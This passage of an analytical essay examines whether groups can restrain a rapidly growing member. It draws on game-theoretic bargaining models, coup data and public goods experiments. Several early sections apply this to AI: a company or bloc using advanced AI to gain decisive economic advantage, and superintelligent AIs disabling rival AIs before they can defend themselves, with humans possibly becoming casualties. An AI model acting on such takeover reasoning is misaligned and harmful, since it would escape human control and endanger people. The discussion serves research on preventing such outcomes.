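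Davidson also considers whether a bloc would hold together after outgrowing the rest. If 51 of 100 equal people outgrew the other 49, then 26 of them could do the same to the remaining 25. Foreseeing this, the 51 might never start. He answers that a shared ideology, binding commitments or a national government could prevent further splits. The coalition models suggest another answer, since by Egorov and Sonin's rule for almost equal members, 63 of the 100 could break away and stay together.

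The second argument in Forethought's essay is about unclaimed resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that took these resources in proportion to its output could make a temporary lead permanent, because others could later copy its technology but not its resources. Taking a proportional amount would not increase the country's share, but its lead would grow if being first brought it more than that.

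Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, including a preventive attack on the rising country. Non-military enforcement would also be difficult in his scenario, because a country could outgrow the others without breaking any existing international norm, and an institution that punishes only violations would have no grounds to act. The other countries would need to agree in advance on a rule about growth itself, sharing technology, or claiming resources.

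A single company would have less time, because it might have to outgrow the rest of the world before a rival matched its AI. Forethought supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to exceed the world's $400 trillion, so its capital would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, which Davidson thought likely soon after AGI, this would take almost nine years. He considered success unlikely, though he later raised his estimate because the company's AI might be well beyond AGI by then.

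### Copying and embargoes

Davidson considers copying the most serious objection to his first argument. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their technology abroad, and much of the manufacturing would happen in foreign factories. The government would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent this. He thinks the most likely case is one in which a bloc of the US and its allies extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

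Others expect copying to be less of an obstacle. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could gain such an advantage even if AI improved gradually. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that nobody managed this during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades and a whole economy to copy from, whereas a single AI company might keep its ideas secret for the few years or months that mattered. But a company that does not sell its innovations gives up income and may fall behind rivals that do.

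Delays in copying matter more as growth speeds up. If followers copy everything two years late, they are 5 percent behind a leader that doubles every 30 years, but one-sixteenth the size of a leader that doubles every six months. Followers with good AI might copy faster, so the disagreement is partly about how soon they would have such AI.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leading and a following bloc with a gap in the quality of their AI and another in how widely they use it. Each gap shrinks by itself, for example through copying, but also widens the other, because wider use provides experience that improves the technology and better technology encourages wider use. If hardware is plentiful and each gap alone would shrink by 20 percent a year, the lead grows when the product of the two feedback rates (how fast each gap widens the other) exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, as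 it would if both rates were 0.25. A lead can therefore grow even while the follower is copying, and even if AI does not directly speed up its own improvement.

In about 20 percent of Sytsma's simulations, the gaps eventually closed. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the assumptions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the unknown rates evenly from wide ranges. In five-eighths of the draws, better AI directly sped up its own improvement, and these draws produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps.

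Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy resembled an embargo on advanced chips and the supplies needed to expand computing capacity. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but only 6 percent of those with it. Limiting the leader's access to other markets worked in 15 percent of the cases without self-improving AI and under 1 percent of those with it. The success rates without self-improving AI are less certain because only about 80 of those simulations reached a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that the follower can impose an embargo, which may require the cooperation of countries that profit from trading with the leader.

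An embargo against self-improving AI worked better if it began early. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of these cases when it began early, and in 12 percent when it began at a fivefold lead. A group that waits for clear evidence of dominance may therefore lose most of the embargo's benefit.

### Several advanced AIs instead of one

If several actors grow quickly, they may restrain each other. In a draft about what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued that several superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single AI probably will not share them, but a large population will include some that do. Humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

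In this model, whether several AIs survive depends on timing. The first AI can disable the second if preparing an attack takes less time than the second AI's delay plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. For example, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a second AI that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence will be ready in time. If the second AI is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, the first can disable it before it has a defence. An attack is less attractive when there are more AIs, because the attacker must defeat all of them, and when it is uncertain who is ahead.

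Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could become casualties of a lasting conflict between AIs. Bargaining might not prevent one, because the leader could accept concessions and attack later. Encouraging more AI projects could also make it harder for humanity to avoid building dangerous AIs. Coalitions might leave humans out if much stronger AIs don't need them, just as the others had no use for D in the earlier coalition calculation while its power was below 1.

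In their timing model, the shape of growth also doesn't matter, because a completed defence works however strong the attacker has become. Bostrom argued that acceleration matters. In his example, an AI takes nine months to progress from human level to a crossover point and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. If a defence must keep up with the attacker's strength, a rival that completes its defence in time may still be defenceless a few months later.

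## Bargaining models of why coalitions act early, late or never

The risk that a leading AI will accept concessions and attack later is a commitment problem, and political scientists have modelled such problems for states, parties and dictators. Their models start from the puzzle of why fights happen. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement would always leave both better off.

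One explanation is that each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives another, which holds even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and how fast that strength is changing.

### When no bargain can hold

Powell's model, first published in 1999, has a rising side and a declining side. The rising side can stand for a growing member, and the declining side for the coalition that might punish it, treated for now as a single actor. The two sides divide benefits worth 1 in every period. Either side can attack, which ends the bargaining for good and gives the winner all later benefits.

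Powell measures the rising side's power by p, its probability of winning a fight. A fight reduces the declining side's payoff by d per period and the rising side's by r. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period, so a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

If the declining side attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p − d) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, it can at best take all of this period's benefits, which are worth 1. From the next period, the rising side can secure (p(next) − r)/(1 − δ) by fighting and will accept nothing less. Waiting is therefore worth at most

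1 + δ × (1 − p(next) + r) / (1 − δ).

The first amount is larger than the second if

δ × p(next) − p > d + δr.

When this holds, the declining side attacks no matter what the other side promises. If δ is 0.9, both costs are 0.1 and p is now 0.3, the right side of the condition is 0.19.

| Rising side's chance of winning next period | Left side of the condition | Best the declining side can get by waiting | What it gets by attacking |
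|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Peace is possible only if the rise stops below about 0.54, so a rise to 0.5 allows it but a rise to 0.7 does not. Even below that threshold, peace is not certain. With a rise to 0.5, the declining side does better by attacking unless it gets at least 0.6 of this period's benefits.

In the second row, the attack is wasteful for both sides. Peace would be worth 10 in total, of which the rising side would get 5.4. War leaves 8, of which it gets 2. The rising side would willingly give up another 1.4 to prevent the attack, but the declining side already has all of this period's benefits, so the 1.4 would have to come later. The declining side doesn't believe a promise to hand it over later, because the rising side would then have to accept 0.44 per period when it could get 0.6 by fighting.

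The condition cannot hold if p stays constant, because the left side is then zero or negative. This is why players of constant strength can sustain efficient cooperation in repeated-game models if they are patient enough, and why those results may not carry over to a group in which one member grows stronger.

In Powell's model, lower costs of fighting make a bargain harder to sustain, whereas in the earlier models low costs of punishment made enforcement easier to establish. If both costs were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the right side of the condition would be 0.38, and even a rise to 0.7 would allow peace.

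### What a growing member could offer

The rising side loses more than half of its peacetime payoff in the attack, so it has good reason to look for a promise the other side can believe. It could limit its growth to 0.54 and get about 4 instead of 2, but the other side would have to be able to check that it had stopped, and it would have to be unable to start again. If it had savings, it could also pay the 1.4 in advance, since the only problem is that this period's benefits are too small to cover the payment.

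The declining side can make its position worse by conceding a source of power, such as strategic territory, because this strengthens the other side and leads to further demands. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down in these cases for the same reason as when power shifts by itself. A coalition that gave up computing power or weapons to keep the peace would be in this position.

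The declining side might instead use its present strength to establish rules that will outlast that strength. Powell describes a model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo in which two parties take turns in office. In each period, a party gets 1 if only its own policy is in force, nothing if only the other's is, and, say, 0.7 if both are. Each party averages about 0.7 if they leave each other's policies alone, and its share of the time in office if they always overturn them. A party in office 80 percent of the time therefore does better by overturning, and the weaker party is in office too rarely to punish it.

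The weaker party can protect itself by making its policy hard to repeal when it first takes office. Even if this reduces the policy's value by a fifth, the party gets at least 0.56 per period, compared with 0.2 if the parties keep overturning each other's policies. De Figueiredo found some evidence for this behaviour in American states, where fiscal conservatives were more likely, when politically weak, to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending.

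Powell thinks the evidence for his mechanism is strongest in legislatures, where power can change hands overnight. But entrenchment works there because the stronger party obeys the law. A member who is too strong to punish can ignore an entrenched rule, so the rule has to limit how strong the member becomes.

A coalition may attack even a member who isn't growing, because deterrence requires forces that the coalition has to pay for in every period. If p stays at 0.3 in the example, the coalition can keep up to 0.8 per period in peace, before paying for deterrence, and gets 0.6 by fighting. It does better by attacking if deterrence costs more than 0.2 per period and victory would end that expense. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war. The same reasoning applies to any standing enforcement body whose costs never end.

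### Slow growth and delayed attacks

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so slow growth seems safe. In 1999 he suggested that differences in economic growth were too small to cause war this way, although he thought it very hard to choose realistic values for such a simple model.

Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war, meaning an attack by a declining side before its rival becomes stronger, if the shifts continue for long enough. Extending Powell's reasoning over n periods shows why. Even if the rising side gets nothing until then, it must eventually get at least what it could win by fighting in period n. Lasting peace is therefore impossible if

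δⁿ × (p after n periods − r) > p now + d.

In the example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 over three periods satisfies this condition, although none of the steps satisfies Powell's single-period condition. Over four periods, the same rise allows peace. If the two sides are more patient, with δ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the rise can take as long as 40 periods, or one percentage point per period, and still make lasting peace impossible. A patient coalition is therefore more likely than a short-sighted one to attack a slowly growing member.

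Krainin also found that war may come only after a delay. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning will stay at 0.3 for five periods and then jump to 0.7. The declining side can get 0.8 per period while it waits, compared with 0.6 after an attack, so it does better by waiting until just before the jump. A long peace between a group and a growing member is therefore weak evidence that the group has accepted the growth.

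Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* is more sceptical that economic growth causes war. The Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s, but the United States never considered them security threats because both countries chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons. On this view, the dangerous shifts in power come from decisions to arm, which can change a country's position much faster than economic growth does.

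The two views are compatible if economic growth matters mainly when a member can turn it into power. But they suggest watching for different things. A coalition that reacts to growth will sometimes attack a member who would never have armed. One that waits for a decision to arm will have less time to act and may miss the decision, since a member who expects an attack has a strong reason to hide it.

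### A ruler who gains power unseen

Powell's declining side always knows how strong its opponent is. In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), a dictator shares power with a ruling coalition but can use his position to take more of it at the coalition's expense, and the coalition observes this only imperfectly. No court can enforce their agreement, so the coalition can deter him only by threatening a coup.

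The coalition cannot stage a coup every time it suspects the dictator of taking more power, because a coup is risky and the suspicion may be wrong. This lets the dictator take power in small steps, each of which makes a later coup less likely to work if it succeeds. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the coalition can still credibly threaten to remove the dictator, and established once he has so much power that it cannot.

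Suppose a ruler needs five successful steps to become established, and each attempt carries a 20 percent risk of a coup that removes him. Then 33 percent of rulers who keep trying succeed. If better information doubled the risk to 40 percent per step, only 8 percent would. The rest fall early, while those who succeed may rule for decades, which is how Svolik's theory explains the large differences in how long dictators stay in power.

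In Powell's example, the coalition's threat to fight stops being credible after the rise to 0.7. Before the rise, the coalition can get 0.6 per period by fighting. Afterwards it can get only 0.2 by fighting but 0.4 by accepting the ruler's terms, so it has no reason to fight, even though it still could and might win. In Luo's model, where the ruler's power is also the probability that the ruler wins a fight, the ruler can grab power only up to a limit set by the context. Such a limit could protect a coalition even if it didn't notice a grab.

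Coups are common enough to be a real threat. Egorov and Sonin, citing Svolik's data, report that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Svolik's later count for 1946 to 2008, in which about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

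These figures fit the model's assumption that force settles disputes between a dictator and his allies. They don't show how often allies acted because the ruler was taking too much power, since people also stage coups out of ambition or over policy. They also leave out every case in which the threat worked and the ruler kept to the agreement.

### Councils and parties as a way of seeing

If the coalition is weak because its members are poorly informed, regular meetings and shared records should help. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that this is why many dictators accept parties, legislatures and ruling councils. In their model, a ruler promises each ally a share of the benefits of government, but there are none to share in a crisis. Without institutions, an ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether there is a crisis or the ruler has kept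 the benefits.

Suppose real crises occur in 10 percent of periods and the ruler invents one in another 5 percent. If the allies rebelled every time they weren't paid, two thirds of their rebellions would be against a ruler who had done nothing wrong. If a council with access to the accounts could tell real crises from invented ones, the allies could rebel only when he cheated. The council would also protect a ruler who kept the agreement from being overthrown for bad luck, so both sides have a reason to want it.

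The council cannot punish anyone itself, so the allies must still be able to threaten a rebellion. Each must decide whether to join without knowing what the others will do. In Boix and Svolik's model, an ally who supports the ruler receives b if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who joins a challenger receives whatever the challenger offers, less a punishment of r if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds if more than a fraction ρ* of the allies join.

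Each ally has a slightly different impression of the challenger's offer. An ally who is just undecided has no reason to expect many others to join rather than few, and so considers every level of turnout equally likely. The chance of failure is then ρ*, and the ally joins only if the offer seems to be worth more than

ρ* × (b + r).

If half the allies must join, and b and r are both 1, the offer must be worth more than 1. If the ruler stops paying, b falls to 0 and an offer above 0.5 is enough, so breaking the agreement puts him at risk. But suppose he has grown stronger, so that 80 percent must join and r is 3. Then even if he pays his allies nothing, the offer must be worth more than 2.4, so he is safer than he was when he was weaker and kept the agreement.

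A council can reveal a violation to allies who will do nothing about it. Boix and Svolik predict that rulers abandon such institutions once power has shifted clearly in their favour. If they are right, a ruler closing a council is a poor warning sign, because it happens after the allies have lost the ability to respond.

Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party. Boix and Svolik tested their prediction using export concentration and the end of the Cold War as indirect measures of shifts in power between rulers and allies. Both were related to whether a legislature existed, in the direction they expected. They also found that leaders with such institutions stayed in office longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns.

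This is weak support for the theory. Export concentration and the end of the Cold War could affect legislatures for many other reasons, and a coalition that is already stable may be more likely to set up a council. A long tenure might also mean either that the ruler and his allies trust each other or that he has escaped their control.

### Leaving resistance to others

In the models so far, the coalition either acts as one or its members worry that too few others will join. A coalition can also fail because several of its members are each strong enough to stop the ruler alone. Each would then prefer another to take the risk, which is the second-order free-rider problem among the powerful.

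In Powell's example with a rise to 0.7, suppose the coalition has been getting 0.8 per period. Before subtracting the cost of fighting, an attack is worth 7 to the coalition and waiting is worth 4.4, so attacking gains it 2.6. The fighting costs 1 in total, so attacking is clearly worthwhile for a single actor. If the coalition has four equal members who share the cost, each gains 0.4. But if one of them has to do all the fighting, that member gains 0.65 from the result, bears the full cost of 1 and ends up worse off. In this example, a member is willing to fight alone only if the coalition has no more than two members, even if any member of a larger coalition could win just as easily.

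The problem remains when the gain doesn't have to be divided, as with freedom from arbitrary arrest. Suppose each member gains 1 if anybody stops the ruler, and whoever does so loses 0.3. Each member would rather act alone than let the ruler continue, but would prefer that somebody else act. If members decide independently and all reason in the same way, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting, which requires a 30 percent chance that none of the others will act.

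| Members able to stop the ruler alone | Chance that a given member acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 20 | 6% | 28% |

In this calculation, the group becomes less safe as the number of capable defenders rises. A weak coalition is still not better than a strong one, because a single capable member may be absent, bribed or mistaken, and a ruler has less to fear if nobody is strong enough to act alone. But extra strength is partly wasted unless the group also decides who must use it. If all 20 members know which one of them is responsible and that the others will not step in, that member does best by acting.

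The allies in Boix and Svolik's model avoid this problem because only those who join a successful rebellion share in its rewards, while those who stay loyal to the fallen ruler lose everything. An ally who expects the rebellion to succeed therefore wants to join. More allies can help or hurt, depending on whether the benefits of stopping the ruler can be limited to participants, as offices and confiscated property can, or go to everyone, as the protection of a general rule does.

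Free-riding becomes harder as the ruler grows, because each member's absence matters more. Suppose a coalition has ten members with a power of 1 each, their powers add up, and the ruler's power doubles every year. When the ruler's power is just below 1, any member can stop the ruler alone, so the other nine can stay out. Three years later, at least eight members are needed, so at most two can stay out.

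When power is between 9 and 10, all ten are needed, so nobody can leave the work to others. At this rate of growth, that stage lasts less than two months. The difficulty in Boix and Svolik's model also returns, because each member will act only if confident that all the others will. A coalition that counts on urgency to overcome free-riding would have to organise everyone in that time.

### Weighing the three failures

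A coalition can attack a member who would have kept the rules, fail to notice the growth of one who would break them, or see the danger and wait for others to deal with it. Powell's example can be used to compare the first two mistakes. Suppose the coalition gets 0.8 per period, and the other side's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. Attacking now is worth 6 to the coalition, while waiting is worth 8 if the growing member keeps to the present division after the rise and 4.4 if it exploits its new strength.

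The coalition therefore loses 2 if it attacks unnecessarily and 1.6 if it fails to attack when it should have. It should attack if it thinks the member has less than a 44 percent chance of keeping to the division. It would attack a member with a 40 percent chance, and two in five such attacks would be mistakes. If the member's growth continued beyond 0.7, the coalition would lose more by failing to attack, and it would have reason to attack members who were even more likely to keep to the division.

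Measures against one failure can make another worse. Acting on weaker evidence detects more members who are growing too strong, but leads to more unnecessary attacks. Requiring a large majority before acting prevents some of those attacks, but gives a growing member more time. Adding members makes the coalition stronger, but gives each member more reason to leave the work to the rest. Appointing one member to enforce the rules solves this free-rider problem, but that member may then need watching too, as in Svolik's account of dictators.

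Better information reduces the first two failures. If there is a 50 percent chance that the member will keep the rules, the coalition's best choice without more information is to wait, which is worth 6.2 on average. If it could find out in advance whether the member would keep them, it would wait if the member was trustworthy and attack if not, for an average of 7. The information is therefore worth 0.8, or 8 percent of everything the two sides have to share. The coalition gains this much only if it gets the information before the member's rise, because afterwards it does better to accept the member's terms than to fight.

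Much of what the coalition would need to know is also about the future. A member may sincerely intend to keep the present division, then change its mind once it can get at least twice as much by force. The coalition can observe what a member is building more easily than it can predict what the member will want later, which is a reason to prefer limits on growth that it can check over judgements about the member's character.

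## Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents

The bargaining models start with a coalition that already has the means to punish. Members of a group without enforcement must first decide whether they want it. Laboratory experiments show how people decide this and roughly how many rounds they need. In some of these experiments players have unequal power, and in a few their wealth can grow.

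### Choosing a group that punishes

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people move between a group with punishment and a group without it. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023).

Twelve people play for 30 rounds. In each round they choose a group, receive 20 tokens and decide how many to contribute. Contributions grow by 60 percent and are split equally among the group's members. All players then receive another 20 tokens. Players in the punishing group can spend these on each other, and each token spent either takes 3 tokens from another member or gives them 1.

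The table compares the original experiment with those from four of the later laboratories. The last column shows how many more tokens players earned in the punishing group than in the other group.

| Laboratory | Chose punishment in round 1 | Chose punishment in round 30 | Contribution in round 30, with and without punishment | Extra earnings in round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 37% | 93% | 19.3 and 3.2 | 9.5 |
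| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 and 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 and 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 and 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 and 2.2 | 1.3 |

In five of the seven laboratories, the original result held by all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the extra earnings were too small to distinguish from chance, and at the end a third of the Oxford players still preferred a group without punishment.

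Players who chose punishment early earned less at first. In the first four rounds of the original experiment, they earned 36.7 tokens per round, compared with 42.6 in the other group. After round 5, they earned 47.1, compared with 41.4. In Valencia, the punishing group clearly earned more only after round 10.

These figures allow a rough check on the earlier estimate of the time to establish enforcement, which used an advantage of 0.1 per round. In the original experiment, the ratio of players with punishment to players without it grew at an average rate of about 0.11 per round. The rate was 0.10 in Zurich and 0.01 in Oxford. At the original rate, punishment would spread from 5 to 95 percent of a population in about 55 rounds, and at Oxford's rate it would take almost 600. Because the rate can vary this much under identical rules, a group that has to organise before a deadline can't rely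 on the average.

Enforcement also depended on a minority of high contributors. Between 16 and 30 percent of them, depending on the laboratory, punished low contributors. This was enough because each token spent on punishment removed 3 from the person punished. In a group of 12 where everyone else contributes fully, a defector gains 17.3 tokens, which punishers can remove by spending 5.8 in total. If 22 percent of the other 11 members punish, as in the original experiment, each has to spend about 2.4. If one member became so hard to hurt that each token removed only 1, each punisher would have to spend about 7.

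Players could also leave defectors behind, as in the models where members can opt out. The group without punishment lost most of its contributors, so its remaining defectors had few people to exploit.

### Refusing to be bound while others stay free

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied groups that could not leave a defector behind. Four people played for 20 rounds. At the start of each round, they said whether they were willing to join an organisation that punished any member who did not contribute everything. The willing players learned how many of them there were, and the organisation formed only if they all then agreed. Members shared its costs. It could not punish outsiders, who still benefited from the members' contributions.

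In the token game from the first section, three members of such an organisation would each get 24 tokens, minus their share of its cost, while the outsider would get 44. Without the organisation, nobody contributes and everyone gets 20. Three players who care only about their own tokens should therefore form it if it costs less than 12 tokens in total, even though the outsider gains much more.

In the experiment, players usually refused to do this, which Kosfeld and colleagues attributed to a dislike of unequal outcomes. By the final rounds, 70 to 100 percent of groups had formed an organisation, and on average about three quarters of these organisations included all four players. Total contributions were higher and more stable than in groups that could not form an organisation.

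Such a refusal works like costly punishment. If the organisation in the token game costs nothing, a willing member who blocks an organisation of three gives up 4 tokens, and the outsider loses 24. This gives the outsider good reason to join next time.

This pressure depends on how much the outsider needs the group. If the fourth player could produce the same benefits alone, the other three would lose 4 tokens each by refusing, while the fourth would lose little. A strong member could then prevent enforcement by staying out, because the rest would rather have no institution than one that binds only them. Kosfeld and colleagues compared this to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the agreement would succeed without it.

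In this experiment a central authority imposes the sanctions, so members decide only whether to create it. They don't have to punish anyone themselves.

### Handing power to one punisher

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let group members choose who should do the punishing. The 350 participants played in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 units per round, and each unit contributed returned 0.3 to every member. Everyone started with a punishment power of 1 and could give some or all of it to others. For each unit a player spent on punishment, the punished member lost a number of units equal to the punisher's power.

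Concentrating power makes punishment cheaper. A player who contributes nothing saves 14 units, and four punishers with a power of 1 each must spend a total of 14 units to cancel that gain. If three of them give their power to the fourth, that player has a power of 4 and can cancel the gain by spending only 3.5 units.

Players in all groups contributed about half their units, or about 10, in the first round. Contributions then fell by about 0.28 units per round in groups that could not transfer power and rose by about 0.18 per round in groups that could. These rates imply that contributions reached about 5 units in the first kind of group and about 13 in the second by the end of the experiment.

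Cheaper punishment explains only part of this. In a third set of groups, Gross and colleagues imposed the same transfers of power that other groups had chosen. Contributions in these groups fell by about 0.06 per round, a rate not significantly different from that in groups without transfers. When members could choose, they gave power mostly to people who had contributed and punished free-riders. Those who gave power away had mostly punished little themselves, so second-order free-riders supported enforcement by making someone else's punishment more effective.

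Cooperation still declined in 10 of the 27 groups that could choose. These groups had started with contributions similar to those of the successful groups, but they spread power among their members or gave it to someone who did not reliably punish free-riders.

The powerful members earned less than average because they spent their own units to punish others. This is encouraging, but the experiment gave them little opportunity to abuse their position. They could destroy other players' earnings but not take them, and the others could withdraw their power at the start of any round. Outside the experiment, a group does not grant a growing member its power, so it cannot withdraw that power in the same way.

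### One strong player among weaker ones

In *Asymmetric enforcement of cooperation in a social dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) studied groups of four in which one player could punish more effectively than the other three from the start. They reasoned that the strong player might enforce cooperation alone, which would solve the second-order free-rider problem. But that player would also have less to fear from the others, and if they free-rode, the others might copy them.

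Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) report in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* that unequal power did not change contributions, the use of punishment or average payoffs. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, but punished more and earned more.

One possible reason is that Nikiforakis and colleagues kept the group's average effectiveness constant when they introduced inequality. Suppose the average is 3, and the strong player removes 6 tokens for each token spent while the others remove 2. In the token game, three weak players who spend 3 tokens each would still take 18 tokens from a strong defector, more than the 12 it gains, so together they could still make defection unprofitable.

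Groups may also leave punishment to their strongest member without discussing it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that players did this even when the strongest member lost money by punishing. Leaving punishment to one member addresses the problem in the bargaining models, where several capable members each wait for another to act, but it doesn't help if the strongest member is the defector.

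Bone and colleagues studied pairs, so no coalition could form. In each of two experiments, 120 people played 50 rounds with a partner of equal strength and 50 with a partner of unequal strength. Punishing always cost the punisher 1 unit. A weak player's punishment took 1 unit from the partner, while a strong player's took 4 in the first experiment and 6 in the second. The table shows how often players punished a partner who had cooperated less than they had.

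| | Weak against weak | Weak against strong | Strong against strong | Strong against weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (2015) | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |
| Second experiment (2016) | 19% | 14% | 30% | 41% |

Strong players punished more in both experiments, especially when their partner was weak. Weak players punished strong partners slightly less than weak ones in the second experiment, but more often in the first. The experiments therefore don't clearly support the idea that weak members stop punishing once a partner is stronger. Bone and colleagues suggested that strong partners in the laboratory may not be frightening enough, since the worst they can do is take a small, known amount of money.

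The second experiment confirmed that being punished didn't make players cooperate more in the next round. In the first, it sometimes made them less likely to cooperate. When both players were strong, 22 percent of defectors switched to cooperation after a cooperating partner punished them, compared with 71 percent when the partner cooperated without punishing. Players also retaliated in 21 to 24 percent of cases after a strong partner punished them, but never after a weak partner did.

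The second experiment let players vary how much they cooperated, in case an all-or-nothing choice had hidden the effect of punishment. Each player chose to cooperate for zero to five seconds, and the player who chose the shorter time received a bonus of 6 units. A player who chose two seconds when the partner chose three would earn 8 units and leave the partner with 2. If a strong partner then punished the defector, the defector would have 2 units and the partner 1. The defector would still be ahead, which may explain why punishment didn't work on players who mainly wanted to beat their partner.

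The threat of punishment may have mattered more than its use. In the first experiment, weak players cooperated in 77 percent of rounds with strong partners and 70 percent with weak ones. Strong players cooperated in 84 and 78 percent, respectively. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

The strong players' figures are more relevant here because they compare players whose partners can punish effectively with players whose partners cannot. Cooperation was only 6 percentage points lower without effective punishment, so most strong players apparently had other reasons to cooperate, such as expecting their partner to do the same. A group might therefore see little change in behaviour when one member becomes too strong to punish, at least for a while. Because the experiment used pairs, it did not measure how much a coalition would have added.

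### Wealth that carries over

In most public goods experiments, players receive the same number of new tokens in every round, so successful defectors never gain strength. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) linked the rounds by converting earnings into the next round's tokens, so punishment could leave the group with less to use in the next round. The conversion rate prevented exponential growth and limited inequality, and their results were close to those of ordinary experiments.

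Gächter, Mengel and colleagues (2017) removed this limit in *Growth and inequality in public good provision*. In groups of four, each player starts with 20 tokens and plays for 10 or 15 periods. Each token contributed returns 0.375 tokens to every member, and players carry all their tokens over to the next period. In half of the main groups, players can also spend a token to remove 3 from another player.

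These rules can produce a race between the group's enforcement and a free-rider's growing wealth. Suppose three members always contribute everything, the fourth contributes nothing, and nobody punishes at first. Each contributor's wealth grows by 12.5 percent per period, while the free-rider keeps everything it has and receives as much as each contributor does.

| After period | Free-rider's wealth | Three contributors' combined wealth | Share of their wealth they must spend to take all of the free-rider's | Share of its wealth it must spend to take all of theirs |
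|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 68 | 21% | 53% |
| 3 | 96 | 85 | 38% | 30% |
| 5 | 164 | 108 | 51% | 22% |
| 10 | 425 | 195 | 73% | 15% |

After three periods, the free-rider is richer than the other three members combined. After ten, the others could still ruin it, but only by spending most of what they have, while the free-rider could ruin them cheaply. Gächter and colleagues noted this asymmetry and argued that rich members could become largely "immune" to punishment by poor ones. They also pointed out that the richest members would usually be free-riders, so free-riders might hold most of the power to punish.

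Punishing early would take few tokens from the contributors, but it also destroys tokens that could have grown. If everyone contributes everything, a group's wealth grows by half in each period. A token destroyed in the first of ten periods could therefore have become 38 tokens by the end. Spending 1 token to remove 3 in that period can leave the group with up to 154 fewer tokens at the end, almost twice its starting wealth of 80.

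In the actual groups, the option to punish raised contributions in the ten-period games but did not make groups richer. Players who could punish contributed about 60 percent of their wealth throughout. Without that option, the share fell from 55 to about 35 percent. Median wealth after ten periods was 143 tokens with punishment and 299 without. The groups that could punish included the richest group overall, with 2,724 tokens, and several that ended with nothing.

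Whether punishment made groups poorer is less certain. In the ten-period games, average wealth was higher with punishment because a few groups did very well. In the 15-period games, the average was 713 tokens with punishment and 1,503 without, but groups' rankings by final wealth did not differ clearly between the two conditions.

Early inequality was associated with lower later wealth only in groups that could punish. Gächter and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone is equally rich and 1 when one member has everything. In the ten-period games with punishment, groups that later became richer than the median had an average coefficient of 0.11 in period 2, compared with 0.27 for the rest. Without punishment, the richer and poorer groups had the same average.

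In the ten-period games with high inequality, players spent more on punishing people who had contributed a larger share than they had, and less on punishing those who had contributed a smaller one. This fits the idea that inequality starts a cycle of punishment and revenge. In the 15-period games, however, players spent more on punishing those who had contributed a smaller share.

Gächter and colleagues also ran groups in which they divided all wealth equally after each period. Average contributions rose by 42 tokens with punishment and 26 without, and punishment now raised contributions by about 24 tokens. Punishment may therefore work in a growing group if the group prevents large differences in wealth. The evidence is only suggestive, because Gächter and colleagues also paid players in these groups for one randomly chosen period instead of the last. They did this to offset some of the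 extra incentive to contribute that equal division creates.

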